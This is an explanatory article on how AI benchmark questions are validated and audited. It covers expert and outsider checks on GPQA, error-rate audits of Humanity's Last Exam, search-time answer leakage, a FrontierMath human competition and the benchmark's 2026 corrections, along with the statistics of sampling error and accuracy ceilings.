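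Humanity's Last Exam prioritised breadth, with 13,000 submissions each reviewed one to three times in the first round. At three to five minutes per review, that takes 650 to 3,250 hours. Two blind 15-minute answers per submission would have taken 6,500 hours and, at GPQA's average rate, cost $650,000, more than the entire prize fund. The organisers could have saved most of that time by reviewing with rubrics first and asking for blind answers only on the 2,500 questions they published. The blind answers would then have taken 1,250 hours, plus some extra to replace questions that failed.

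*ChemExplain* instead concentrated on 600 questions and collected eight answers to each. Those 4,800 answers would have been enough to give each of its 1,264 candidate questions two, with nearly half left over, but the organiser learns more about each question from eight. If seven of eight chemists choose the same option and the answer key disagrees, the key is probably wrong, whereas the organiser can't tell when two validators split one to one. Starting with two validators and adding more only when they disagree would cost less, but it wouldn't catch mistakes that both make.

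In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Greg Burnham, who leads the organisation's benchmarking team, argues that GPQA's expensive checking was worth it. He points out that the benchmark appeared at the end of 2023 and that models didn't really saturate it until two years later, while they saturated some supposedly hard mathematics benchmarks much sooner. The difficulty of GPQA's questions also helped it last, but with many wrong answer keys it would have stopped distinguishing between the best models earlier.

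Reviewers' time, as well as money, can limit the number of checks. For Epoch AI's benchmark of unsolved problems, many mathematicians can write problems at the same time, but Burnham reviews all of them himself and calls this a limiting factor. Having one reviewer keeps the standard consistent, but hiring more writers eventually just makes the queue longer, unless some of them are willing to review each other's problems, as GPQA's experts did.

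## Testing questions on skilled outsiders with web access

Two experts can also agree on the answer to a question that takes no expertise, such as the boiling point of ethanol, which anyone can look up. GPQA's organisers therefore gave each question to three non-expert validators from other fields, who could search the web freely. The validators spent over 30 minutes per question on average, but Zollicoffer and colleagues report that the validators got only 34% right. Guessing among the four options would get 25% right on average.

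### Why experts have to do better than outsiders

The outsiders' 34% score on GPQA doesn't by itself show that the questions are sound, because faulty questions can also produce low scores. If an organiser chose each answer key at random from four options, outsiders and experts would both score 25%. Judged by the outsiders' score alone, those questions would seem even more Google-proof than GPQA's. On GPQA, however, experts scored 65%, 31 percentage points higher than the outsiders, and a set of faulty questions could not produce that gap.

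| Kind of question | Experts | Outsiders with web access |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and needs expertise | Mostly match the key | Mostly don't |
| Sound but easy to look up | Mostly match | Mostly match |
| Sound but too hard for anyone in the time allowed | Mostly don't | Mostly don't |
| Wrong answer key | Mostly don't | Mostly don't |

Organisers need answers from both outsiders and experts to identify questions that require expertise. Outsiders may be marked wrong because the answer key is wrong, and experts may answer correctly even when the answer is easy to look up.

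The outsiders also spent more than twice the 15 minutes that the rough breakdown lists for each expert, so greater effort by the experts can't explain the gap.

### What three outsiders can show about one question

According to Zollicoffer and colleagues, questions in the Diamond subset also had to defeat most of their non-expert validators. With three validators, that means at least two wrong answers. If each has an independent chance *p* of being right, the chance of at least two wrong answers is

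(1 − *p*)^3 + 3*p*(1 − *p*)^2

| Chance that each outsider is right | All three wrong | At least two wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (guessing among four options) | 42% | 84% |
| 34% (GPQA's average) | 29% | 73% |
| 50% | 13% | 50% |
| 80% | 1% | 10% |

The rule removes most questions that are easy to look up, but it is much worse at separating questions on which outsiders can only guess from those they answer correctly half the time. Suppose an organiser wants only the first kind and starts with equal numbers of each. The rule keeps 84% of the first kind and 50% of the second, so outsiders can only guess on 63% of the remaining questions. Requiring all three outsiders to be wrong would raise this to 77%, but would discard more than half of the questions the organiser wants.

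An organiser could sort questions more accurately by using more validators, such as fifteen per question, and keeping the questions that at most five answer correctly. This would sort about 85% of the questions in each group correctly. At 35 minutes per validator and GPQA's average pay, it would cost about $875 per question.

Three validators per question are enough, however, to measure outsiders' accuracy across the whole dataset. They give 1,344 answers to 448 questions, and if those answers are independent, the standard error of a 34% score is only about 1.3 percentage points. GPQA's organisers could therefore be confident that outsiders did slightly better than guessing and far worse than experts, though they couldn't be confident about any particular question.

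Selecting questions by this rule also makes the outsiders' original answers a misleading measure of difficulty. Suppose three outsiders answer each question, and each has a 50% chance of getting it right. Among the questions that at least two of them get wrong, a quarter have no correct answers and three quarters have one. The outsiders' recorded accuracy on the selected questions is therefore 25%, the same as guessing, although new outsiders would still score 50%. The organiser has to test new people on a filtered set to find out how hard it is for outsiders.

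Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested new people on part of Diamond, though for a different purpose. They recruited lay people through Prolific, a website that finds participants for studies. On 88 questions, individuals scored 38%, the majority answer was right 44% of the time, and GPT-5-mini scored 68%. GPQA's skilled outsiders scored 34% on the wider set, although lay people might be expected to do worse than them. The sample is small enough for the difference to be chance, but the result gives no sign that the selected questions are harder for outsiders than the rest.

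An organiser can learn more from the validators by recording which options they chose and where they looked. If three validators guess at random among four options, the chance that they all pick the same wrong one is less than 5%. When all three do, they have probably found the same misleading page, or the answer key is wrong. In the carbon-13 example, two of the three outsiders chose 4 because they had found a description of the room-temperature spectrum.

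A correct answer is also easier to interpret if the outsider links to its source. Three outsiders guessing at random have a 58% chance of producing at least one correct answer, so the organiser can't reject a question just because one of them got it right. But if that outsider links to a page that states the answer, the answer can be found by searching, whatever the other two chose.

### Using search models instead of people

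The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam tested its questions on AI models instead of skilled outsiders. After releasing the dataset, they compared models' answers to each question with and without search tools, using GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o search and Perplexity Sonar (Phan et al.). If a model was right with search and wrong without it, they flagged the question as potentially searchable. They then checked these questions by hand and removed any that a web search easily found.

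The manual step is necessary because the comparison flags some questions by chance. A model that guesses among five options both times has a 16% chance of being wrong without search and right with it. The comparison also misses some questions, because a search model may fail to find a page that a person or a later model would find. And if the answer key is wrong and the search model finds the correct answer online, the comparison counts the model as wrong, so nobody reviews the question.

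Phan and colleagues report that leading models scored about the same before and after the removals. This is weak evidence that few questions were searchable, because the procedure targets questions that models get wrong without search. For example, if a model without search scored 8.0% and the organisers then removed 5% of the questions, all of which it had answered incorrectly, its score would rise only to 8.4%.

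Models with search tools still do better on the benchmark. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, note that Grok 4 scored 25.4% on Humanity's Last Exam without web access and 38.6% with it. They also tested Tongyi DeepResearch, an AI agent that searches the web and reads pages in several steps, on 149 of the benchmark's medical questions. It scored 15.4% without search and 24.8% with it, a gain of 14 questions.

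Some of that gain could come from finding the benchmark's questions and answers online. On another medical test, the agent once found a question and its answer on Chegg, a homework website, and adopted that answer over its own reasoning. Wang and colleagues used another AI model to look for such leaks in the pages the agent had read. On the 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, they found three leaked answers, and the agent got all three questions right. Leaks therefore explain at most three of the 14 extra correct answers, unless the detector missed some. On a different dataset, it caught 83% of the leaks that people had identified.

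Wang and colleagues give a higher estimate of the inflation, about four percentage points. They compare the agent's overall score with its score of 20.8% on the 77 questions for which its searches returned no sites likely to host benchmark material. The comparison assumes that those 77 questions were as hard as the others. By either estimate, leaks account for less than half of the gain, and ordinary research probably accounts for some of the rest.

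The agent averaged about 14 steps per question. Phan and colleagues claim only that a quick web search won't answer their questions, and a question can meet that standard even if a longer search helps. Epoch AI lets models search the web on FrontierMath because the problems are private and looking up mathematical papers is permitted. An organiser who wants to measure what a model can work out from memory has to turn search off.

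### Why a Google-proof label needs a date

GPQA's outsiders used the web as it was in or before 2023, when the organisers collected the questions. An answer that was hard to find then may be easy to find now. For example, Humanity's Last Exam accepted questions based on unpublished research, and such a question can become searchable once its writer publishes the work.

Publishing a benchmark also puts its questions and answers on the web, where other sites may copy them. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports a web search for 513 questions from MMLU, an older general-knowledge test. The study counted 13.8% of them as leaked, meaning that the top five search results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. It checked only the short extracts shown in the search results, so opening the pages might have revealed more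 leaked questions.

Wang and colleagues found the same problem on medical tests. Their agent came across the answers to about 24% of the questions they used from MedMCQA, a 2022 test based on Indian medical entrance exams, and about 1% of those from MedXpertQA, a 2025 test. The gap may be because the older test has had longer to spread online, but it may also be because revision websites often post exam questions.

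The result also depends on the search tool. On 100 questions from MedQA, a test based on medical licensing exams, Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of them. Step Deep Research did so for nine and Valyu Deep Research for none. Wang and colleagues suggest that Valyu relies on selected sources such as PubMed, a database of medical papers. When they gave Valyu questions written from PubMed abstracts, it found the answers to 78% of them.

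A useful label would therefore state when and for how long the outsiders searched, which tools they used and what they already knew. The chemist's question might be labelled "Google-proof in March 2026 for people with doctorates in other subjects, given 30 minutes and no AI assistant". If someone later posts a worked solution on a forum, the label is still true, but the organiser can no longer assume that a new group of outsiders would fail.

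### When outsiders can ask an AI model

The most important change since GPQA is that an outsider can now give the whole question to an AI model. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, measured how much this helps on eight sets of biology tasks related to biosecurity. Novices with access to AI models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). Experts with only the internet had taken four of the sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three.

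This undermines the comparison between experts and outsiders. If outsiders with AI do better than experts without it, their success shows that a person no longer needs the expertise to produce the answer. The questions may still require expertise, which the AI model may have supplied.

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, AI models working alone often did even better than the novices who used them. People don't always get the best answer out of a model, or recognise it when they see it. Xu and colleagues found something similar when they showed people a model's two most likely answers to each of 122 questions, with a short explanation of each answer. They chose the questions from several benchmarks because the model had low confidence in its answers.

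People's accuracy rose from 28% to 38%, about the same as the model's own. About two thirds of the benefit came from questions that the model had answered correctly, where people's accuracy rose by 17 percentage points. On the other questions, their accuracy rose by five points, which was not statistically significant. People also tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

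Outsiders who use the same AI model also no longer give independent answers. If an organiser repeated GPQA's check on Diamond today and all three outsiders copied their answers from Claude Fable 5, which scores 94%, the majority rule would keep only about 12 of the 198 questions. In effect, the organiser would be screening the questions against a model, and many of the 12 could have wrong answer keys.

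The organiser could ban AI models instead, but would then measure how well people do with tools that many of them no longer use without AI. Such a ban is also hard to enforce when people work at home, though easier in a supervised room.

### The FrontierMath competition

Epoch AI held a FrontierMath competition in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on 30 March 2025. Unlike GPQA's check, the competition was meant to provide a human score to compare with the models' scores, and Epoch AI invited people who were good at mathematics instead of outsiders to the subject.

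Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes about forty participants, a mix of exceptional undergraduates and people who had or were pursuing a relevant graduate degree. They formed eight teams of four or five and had 4.5 hours for 23 problems. They could search the internet and write code, but could not use generative AI or contact anyone outside their team.

Seven of the problems were general and could be understood by a strong undergraduate. The other 16 were advanced problems in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory, chosen to suit the experts taking part. Teams earned two points for each advanced problem, one for each general problem, and an extra point for each area in which they solved at least one problem. This scoring discouraged teams from spending all their time on the general problems.

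The top three teams won prizes of $1,000, $800 and $400. If each member of a winning team received the full amount, this would fit the $10,000 that Epoch AI had announced. The other participants received $150.

| | Share of the 23 problems solved |
|---|---|
| Average team | 19% |
| Range for most teams | 13% to 26% |
| Solved by at least one team | About 35% |
| o4-mini, one attempt | 22% |

OpenAI's o4-mini solved five problems, each of which at least one team had also solved. The average team solved between four and five, so the difference between its 19% and the model's 22% is less than one problem. The 35% is not a fair comparison with the model either, because it combines eight human attempts at each problem. However, the 19% probably understates what a well-prepared team could do, since no team had experts in all four advanced areas. Epoch AI estimates human performance on these problems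 at roughly 20% to 30%.

The time limit makes even that range hard to interpret. A team of four had 18 person-hours. If each problem took one person three hours, the team could finish at most six, or 26%, even if it solved everything it tried. A team's score therefore depends heavily on which problems it chooses and when it gives up. The comparison shows only what people and the model could do in an afternoon. Since o4-mini needed only 5 to 20 minutes per problem, people might improve much more than the model if they had a week.

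Epoch AI also tried to estimate a human score for the whole benchmark. Research-level problems made up 70% of the competition and 40% of FrontierMath. Adjusting for this difference raised the average team's score to about 30% and the share of problems solved by at least one team to 52%. But the same adjustment gave o4-mini about 37%, nearly twice its actual score of 19% on the full benchmark, possibly because the easier problems in the competition were unusually easy for their level. Epoch AI still considered 30% to 50% the most informative human baseline, and expected models to pass it by the end of 2025.

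On about 15 of the 23 problems, no answer from any team or from o4-mini was marked correct. These problems may have been too hard to solve in an afternoon. But the competition took place more than a year before Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, so some of the 15 may have had wrong answer keys.

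## Estimating how many answer keys are wrong

Someone who knows the subject has to work through a question again to find out whether its answer key is right. Doing this for thousands of questions takes a lot of expert time, so auditors usually estimate the key error rate from a random sample. This rate is the share of questions whose key is wrong or whose wording allows no single answer.

### Reading the result of a sample

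If auditors find faults in a share *p* of *n* randomly chosen questions, the usual 95% margin of error is ±1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The table gives the margin when 15% of the sample is faulty.

| Questions checked | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 50 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 7.0 |
| 200 | 4.9 |
| 500 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 |

Halving the margin of error requires checking four times as many questions. A sample of 50 can be enough to show that a benchmark has a problem, but it is too small to distinguish an error rate of 6% from one of 24%.

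The margin covers only luck in the choice of questions. Auditors also miss faulty questions and object to sound ones, and a larger sample doesn't correct for either mistake. Let *e* be the true error rate, *d* the share of faulty questions that the auditors catch and *f* the share of sound questions that they wrongly reject. On average they will report an error rate of

*ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*

Suppose reviewers report that 15.4% of questions are faulty. If they catch 70% of faulty questions and never reject a sound one, the true rate is 22%. If they catch 95% but also reject 5% of sound questions, it is about 12%. An organiser can estimate *d*, the share of faulty questions that reviewers catch, by planting questions with known errors in the sample, and *f*, the share of sound questions they reject, by planting questions whose answers are beyond doubt.

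### The organisers' audits of Humanity's Last Exam

The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam audited two samples of 200 questions before releasing the dataset. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, they recruited students from top US universities to solve the questions in full. When a student reported an error, the organisers, the question's author and the auditors discussed it until they agreed.

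In the first round, the organisers mainly looked for types of question that often had errors. These included open-ended questions, questions that relied on rounded numbers, and submissions from authors whose questions reviewers had often rejected. The organisers removed or revised similar questions throughout the dataset. They then drew a new sample for the second round, because they had already examined the first one closely and it no longer represented the rest.

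The process produced an estimated "expert disagreement rate" of 15.4%. With a sample of 200 questions, the margin of error is about 5 points either way, so a set of 2,500 would contain roughly 260 to 510 faulty questions, with a central estimate of 385. The rate can't be a count out of 200, because 15.4% of 200 is 30.8. It could be 30 out of 195, for example, if the auditors left a few questions unresolved.

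Letting authors respond lowers *f*, because an author can explain a step that the student misunderstood. It may also lower *d*, because a student who correctly found an error may defer to the professor who wrote the question. So the 15.4% could be too low even if the sample was representative.

The organisers later had several experts review each question in a subset covering biology, chemistry and health. Phan and colleagues report about 18% disagreement, which would have been 25% if they had counted every question to which even one expert objected. More than a quarter of the questions that drew an objection therefore passed the full review.

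If a single objection is enough to count an answer as wrong, adding reviewers produces more false alarms. When three reviewers each wrongly object to 5% of sound questions, independently of each other, about 14% of those questions draw at least one objection. But requiring more reviewers to agree can miss real errors. Only one reviewer may know of a paper that refutes an answer, just as only one sometimes knew of the paper that confirmed it, and that reviewer has to persuade the others.

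### FutureHouse's audit of chemistry and biology

FutureHouse's outside audit in July 2025, which had prompted the organisers' targeted review, covered the benchmark's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. As Ríos describes it, FutureHouse used Crow, an AI agent built on its open-source software PaperQA2, to search the scientific literature for evidence about each answer and its explanation. Independent subject experts also evaluated the answers.

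FutureHouse reported that published evidence directly contradicted 29% of the answers (about 93 questions), with a 95% confidence interval of ±3.7 percentage points. The literature supported roughly half of the answers, and the remaining fifth were "nuanced", meaning they could be right or wrong depending on how a reader interpreted the question.

The margin of 3.7 points is narrower than the 5-point sampling margin that would be usual for 321 questions. If FutureHouse examined every text-only question in the two subjects, there was no sampling error. The margin presumably reflects uncertainty about how the agent and the experts classified the questions. It wouldn't cover a systematic error, such as a tendency to read a paper about one species or drug as evidence about another.

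bohaska (2025), in *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*, a post on LessWrong, reproduces some of FutureHouse's examples. One question asks how long a pharmacist may keep a single-dose ampule after opening it in a sterile environment. The official answer is one hour, and the writer's explanation cites a chapter of the US Pharmacopeia, which sets standards for preparing medicines.

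FutureHouse read the same chapter and concluded that the one-hour limit applies to single-dose vials but not to ampules, whose contents a pharmacist must use immediately. An independent expert agreed. FutureHouse also found a likely source of the confusion, a slide on the website of California's pharmacy regulator that could be read as applying the limit to both containers. AI research tools often arrived at the official answer through this slide. A reviewer who searched the web for a few minutes might also have found the slide and taken it as confirmation.

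Another example is harder to settle. The question asks what adult snakeflies, a group of predatory insects, have been recorded eating, and the official answer is nectar. The question's writer says that several papers record this, and rules out three of the other options because they name New Zealand species and no snakefly has ever been found in New Zealand. FutureHouse found reports of related insects feeding on nectar, but none of snakeflies doing so. It acknowledged that a record might exist that a search wouldn't find. The failed search casts doubt on the answer but doesn't contradict it the way the pharmacopeia contradicts the one-hour limit.

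The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* described the answers as incorrect or misleading, but FutureHouse had measured how many conflicted with published papers, some of which may themselves be mistaken.

### Why the estimates differ

| Estimate | Questions | What counts as a fault |
|---|---|---|
| 15.4% | Sample of 200 from all subjects | An objection that the organisers, author and auditors agreed was right |
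| 18% | Biology, chemistry and health subset | An objection that stood after several experts had reviewed the question |
| 25% | The same subset | An objection by at least one expert |
| 29% | 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions | Direct conflict with published evidence |

The highest and lowest figures can both be right, because they describe different sets of questions. Biology, medicine and chemistry make up 18% of Humanity's Last Exam. If 29% of those questions and about 12% of the others are faulty, the overall rate is 15.4%.

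The organisers' 18% and FutureHouse's 29% are harder to reconcile, because they cover similar subjects. If one reviewer's objection is enough to count an answer as wrong, the organisers' figure rises to 25%. Phan and colleagues argue that this rule is close to FutureHouse's method and that the difference shows the value of having several reviewers and letting authors respond. Their argument is only partly convincing, because FutureHouse looked for contradicting papers rather than counting experts who disagreed. The two methods may therefore have produced similar rates while flagging different questions. Comparing the lists question by question would show how far they agree.

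FutureHouse's figure could also be higher under a broader definition of an error. Some of the nuanced questions lack the single objectively correct answer that the organisers require, even though no paper contradicts their keys. If all the nuanced questions lack one, nearly half of the 321 questions are faulty.

Phan and colleagues also note that some questions are based on contributors' own experiments. This could explain why FutureHouse found no support for some answers. It explains the 29% less well, because FutureHouse found evidence against those answers. A contributor's unpublished experiment could be right and the published papers wrong, but benchmark users can't check that.

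Their remaining defence is that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option, while outside reviewers looked for a source that proved the answer. But the snakefly question asks what has been recorded, so its answer needs a record of nectar feeding, even if a reader could eliminate most of the options without one. The ampule question, as FutureHouse presents it, has no options. If about a quarter of these 321 questions are multiple choice, as in the whole benchmark, and contradicted answers are equally common in both formats, this defence could apply to at most about 23 of the 93 contradicted answers.

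FutureHouse blamed the errors on the incentive to write questions that AI models get wrong and on the five-minute reviews. The organisers accept that the reviews contributed, and say this is why they invited the public to report errors after release. The effect of the incentive is harder to measure, because none of these audits included draft questions that the models had answered correctly.

Both sides also had an interest in the result. The organisers were judging their own benchmark, and FutureHouse builds the kind of literature-search agent that it used for the audit. This doesn't show that either figure is wrong, but an audit by people with no stake in the benchmark or the tools would be easier to trust.

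### What later audits found in physics

Two audits from September 2026 examined the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam. For *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), researchers wanted problems that would show how models reason, so they kept text-only questions with exact answers and removed those that tested only recall. Of the 99 questions they reviewed closely, 16 had an incorrect or physically impossible reference answer.

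That is 16%, with a margin of error of about 7 points. The researchers later dropped 11 questions, some because the wording was inconsistent or too vague to determine an answer. These may overlap with the 16, so counting every dropped question as faulty would put the total between 16% and 27%.

For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists check questions in their own subfields. To save time, the physicists checked only questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong. They sorted the wrong marks by cause: an incorrect answer from the model, a correct answer that the grading program failed to recognise, or a faulty question or key. On PHYBench, another physics benchmark in the study, a grading program gave no credit for a rope tension of *P*/(3√6) because the key had the same value written as √6*P*/18.

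On Humanity's Last Exam, most of the failures that the auditors examined came from faulty questions or keys. Ansari and colleagues kept 116 of the 202 physics questions. If they found a fault in every question they removed, at least 43% of the set was faulty. That is far above 16%, partly because they also counted ambiguous questions and missing assumptions, and included the recall questions. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a revision of the dataset, reported relatively few defects in physics, so auditors disagree about physics as well as biology.

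The auditors' methods may explain some of this. Those in the physics study could see the model's response as well as the key, and a fluent derivation may have persuaded some of them that the key was wrong. The organisers' auditors heard from the question's author instead, which could have made them more likely to accept the key.

After the corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol's average score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Almost all of the increase comes from the smaller number of questions, since the model averaged about 96 correct answers out of 202 before the audit and 91 out of 116 afterwards. The selection also favoured that model, because the auditors examined only the questions it had failed. Claude Fable 5 had been level with it at 47.0% but reached only 75.7% on the corrected set. The gap is small, and auditing a random sample of the questions would give a fairer comparison.

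### Samples chosen because they look suspicious

Auditors find more errors per hour if they start with questions that strong models fail. For *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, experts checked 40 multiple-choice questions after testing models on the full set. Of the 20 hardest, 16 needed revision or removal, compared with five of the other 20. Applying the combined rate of 53% to the whole benchmark would probably overstate its errors, because the sample overrepresented the hardest questions.

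*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a statistical method that checks whether models that answer one question correctly also tend to answer the others correctly. If that relationship is unusually weak, the question may have a wrong key. When researchers flagged 50 questions this way and checked them by hand, up to 84% had substantial flaws. This helps identify questions to repair, but it doesn't measure how many of the unflagged questions are also wrong.

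An auditor can search for errors and estimate their frequency in the same study by sampling both the questions that no model solves and those that at least one model solves, then weighting the results by the size of each group. Suppose no model solves 500 of a benchmark's 2,500 questions. The auditor checks 100 questions from each group and finds 40 errors in the unsolved group and five in the other. The unsolved group is a fifth of the benchmark, so the estimated error rate is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 5%, or 12%. Combining the two samples without weighting would give 22.5%.

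The margin of error is 3.9 percentage points, slightly smaller than the 4.5 points for a random sample of 200 questions with the same error rate. The auditor also finds 45 faulty questions to repair, while a random sample would contain about 24 on average.

### The accuracy ceiling

GPQA's designer argues in the NYU post that a benchmark with many wrong answer keys can still show which of two weak models is better. He expects models to learn to answer the sound questions before they learn to match the faulty keys, so as long as scores are low, a higher score means that a model knows more science.

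Let *k* be the share of sound questions that a model answers correctly and *m* the share of faulty questions on which it happens to match the key. Its score is

(1 − *e*)*k* + *em*

If *e* is 26%, the designer's rough upper limit for GPQA's full collection, and *m* is zero, a model that can answer 40% of the sound questions scores 30%, and one that can answer 60% scores 44%. The errors shrink the gap from 20 points to about 15, but the better model still scores higher. A model that could answer every sound question would score 74%, which is the accuracy ceiling. The designer proposes estimating this ceiling by the expert agreement rate and paying little attention to differences between models above it.

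Models can score above the ceiling because writers' mistakes are often predictable. In the example of the chemist who recorded fluorine instead of chlorine, a model gets the mark if it makes the same mistake, or if it can find the right answer but predicts that the key lists fluorine. The designer therefore thinks that gains above the ceiling come largely from models getting better at predicting writers' mistakes. He considers this a useful skill in its own right, but it isn't what readers assume a science benchmark measures.

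Experts sometimes reject a correct key, which makes the estimated ceiling too low. A model may then score above it by answering correctly where the experts were wrong. A model may also score above the ceiling because its training data included the questions and answers. Memorisation is the more likely explanation if a model matches a wrong key that nobody would reach by reasoning, such as a number with a random typing error.

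An error rate of 15.4% in Humanity's Last Exam puts the ceiling on scores at about 85%, or between 80% and 90% with the sampling margin. The best score in June 2026 was 64.7%, so the total score could still separate the leading models. Models may have much less room to improve within a subject. For text-only chemistry and biology questions, FutureHouse's error rate implies a ceiling of 71%, while the organisers' rate of 18% implies 82%. If all the questions that Ansari and colleagues removed were faulty, the physics ceiling was about 57%, and GPT-5.6-Sol's original score of 47.3% was already close to it.

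### How many GPQA Diamond questions are faulty

GPQA's designer estimates that 74% to 100% of the questions in Diamond are sound. He thinks the true share is near the top of that range, so he considers scores above 74% meaningful. Later estimates are narrower. LabIndex, a website that catalogues AI benchmarks, reports that Epoch AI believes at least 90% of Diamond questions are valid and about 8% may be invalid. Another LabIndex page gives Epoch AI's estimate as 5% to 10% invalid, with a ceiling of about 95%.

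Recent scores fit the lower end of that range better. *GPQA Diamond*, a ranking by the AI testing company Vals AI, puts Gemini 3.1 Pro first in September 2026 with 95.45%, or 189 of the 198 questions. If 16 questions (8%) were invalid, the model must have matched the key on at least seven of them, even if it answered all 182 valid questions correctly. Guessing among four options would produce that many matches only about 8% of the time. If ten questions were invalid, a model that answered every valid question correctly would need to match the key on only one. But the higher estimate could still be right if some of the invalid questions are answerable despite their errors, like the one about Kraus operators.

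*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) also flagged six of the 165 Diamond questions it analysed, or 3.6%, as suspicious. It used item response theory, which estimates question difficulty and model ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. On the flagged questions, weaker models tended to choose almost at random, while stronger models converged on an option that the key marks as wrong.

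The study counts all six as false alarms because it assumes that GPQA's keys are correct. It notes that experts wrote the wrong options to look plausible to outsiders, so a convincing wrong option would produce the same pattern. That explanation was more persuasive when models knew less than the experts. One flagged question asks which of several problems with genomic data are the most common sources of hard-to-spot errors. Experienced biologists could reasonably disagree about that, and the strongest models agree on an option other than the key's, which is a good reason to ask a few biologists.

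LabIndex gives the expert validators' accuracy on Diamond as 81.3%. Every question in the subset needed at least one correct expert, so if this figure averages the two validators, both were right on about 63% of the questions. On the other 37%, or roughly 74 questions, only one expert matched the key, and the other had made a clear mistake. An auditor with time to check only part of Diamond could start with those questions.

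The top three models in Vals AI's ranking are within 0.75 percentage points of each other, which is equivalent to one and a half questions. Correcting two faulty answer keys could therefore change their order.

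## Correcting a dataset after release

An audit of a sample estimates how many questions are faulty, but repairing a benchmark requires finding out which ones. The cheapest way is to invite the public to report errors. Organisers can also pay people to solve the questions again, have AI models flag suspicious ones for experts to check, or put the whole dataset through a new verification process. Each of these four methods has been used on Humanity's Last Exam, FrontierMath or both.

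### Rewards for error reports and paid re-solving

After releasing Humanity's Last Exam, Phan and colleagues ran a bug bounty until 21 March 2025, rewarding people who reported errors. On 3 April they announced that they had removed all correctly reported errors and finalised the set at 2,500 questions.

A bounty is cheap because organisers pay only for confirmed errors, though someone still has to judge every report. Participants choose which questions to check, and a bounty gives them good reason to check only those that already seem suspicious. Suppose a chemist values her time at $100 an hour and needs half an hour per question. If 15% of the questions are faulty and she catches 70% of those, she finds an error in about one question in ten, so the bounty would have to be about $476 to cover her time. If she checks only questions that look suspicious, and half of those are faulty, about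 $143 is enough.

The lack of an error report is weak evidence that a question is sound. Four months after the bounty for reporting errors in Humanity's Last Exam ended, FutureHouse released an audit of the chemistry and biology questions that still found published evidence against 29% of the answers.

Error bounties are less useful for private benchmarks such as FrontierMath, because outsiders can't report errors in problems they have never seen. Besiroglu and colleagues mentioned an error-bounty programme for FrontierMath in November 2024 and planned to expand it.

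Paid auditors can be assigned to any question, including those that nobody would volunteer to check. At GPQA's average rate, having one expert spend half an hour on each of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam would cost $125,000. At the same rate, five hours on each of the original 350 FrontierMath problems would cost $175,000. Both figures exclude the cost of a further opinion whenever the auditor disagrees with the answer key. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam had auditors re-solve only samples of its questions.

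### The FrontierMath revision

FrontierMath's organisers long believed that it contained few errors. In October 2025, Epoch AI repeated its earlier estimate that 7% of the problems had been faulty at release and said it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%. For a calculation in the same post, it cautiously assumed an error rate of 10%, but the true rate was at least four times as high.

Epoch AI was estimating how many problems were beyond the models of the time. Between them, models had solved 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 (57%) at least once. Epoch AI guessed that further runs would not raise this above 70%, allowed 10% for errors and concluded that the remaining 20% were probably out of reach. It also gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten unsolved problems, and the model solved none of them. The problems may have been too hard, but wrong answer keys would have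 produced the same result.

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced that a review assisted by AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed that most of the flags were valid, and promised new scores after a thorough human review. Version 2 followed a month later, on 12 June, with these changes according to Epoch AI's changelog:

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
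| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% | 42% |

The flags in May covered about 117 problems, a third of the 350, and the final count of faulty problems was 147. Even if every flag was valid, about 30 more faulty problems were found afterwards, either because the AI review was still running or because the mathematicians found errors it had missed.

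Epoch AI removed seven of the 19 faulty problems in Tier 4, the hardest tier, but only five of the 128 in the lower tiers. This may be because few people could repair the Tier 4 problems, though the changelog lists no reasons for the removals.

Neither the changelog nor the newsletter announcing version 2 breaks the errors down by type or explains why peer review missed them. Earlier fixes give some idea of the types. In January 2026, Epoch AI fixed a grading program that had rejected correct answers to one Tier 4 problem and corrected the wording of two other problems, one of them public.

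Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a post by a consultancy, suggests that small errors in a stated answer or a boundary condition can go unnoticed for a long time in problems this difficult. It also says that Epoch AI considers the error rate comparable to that of ImageNet, an older image-recognition dataset. Besiroglu and colleagues made that comparison in 2024 about an estimated error rate of one problem in 20, and it doesn't apply to a rate of 42%.

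Epoch AI reported that every model's score rose after FrontierMath was corrected, while the rankings stayed similar. Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. The rise suggests that many of the errors had caused correct answers to be marked wrong.

Digital Applied reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 35% on version 1 of Tier 4 and 72.5% on version 2, or roughly 17 of 48 private problems and then 30 of 41. Removing seven problems could have raised the score to 41% at most, so the rest of the gain must have come from about a dozen more correct answers. Only 12 Tier 4 problems had been corrected, so GPT-5.5 must have solved nearly all of them, unless chance or different test settings also helped.

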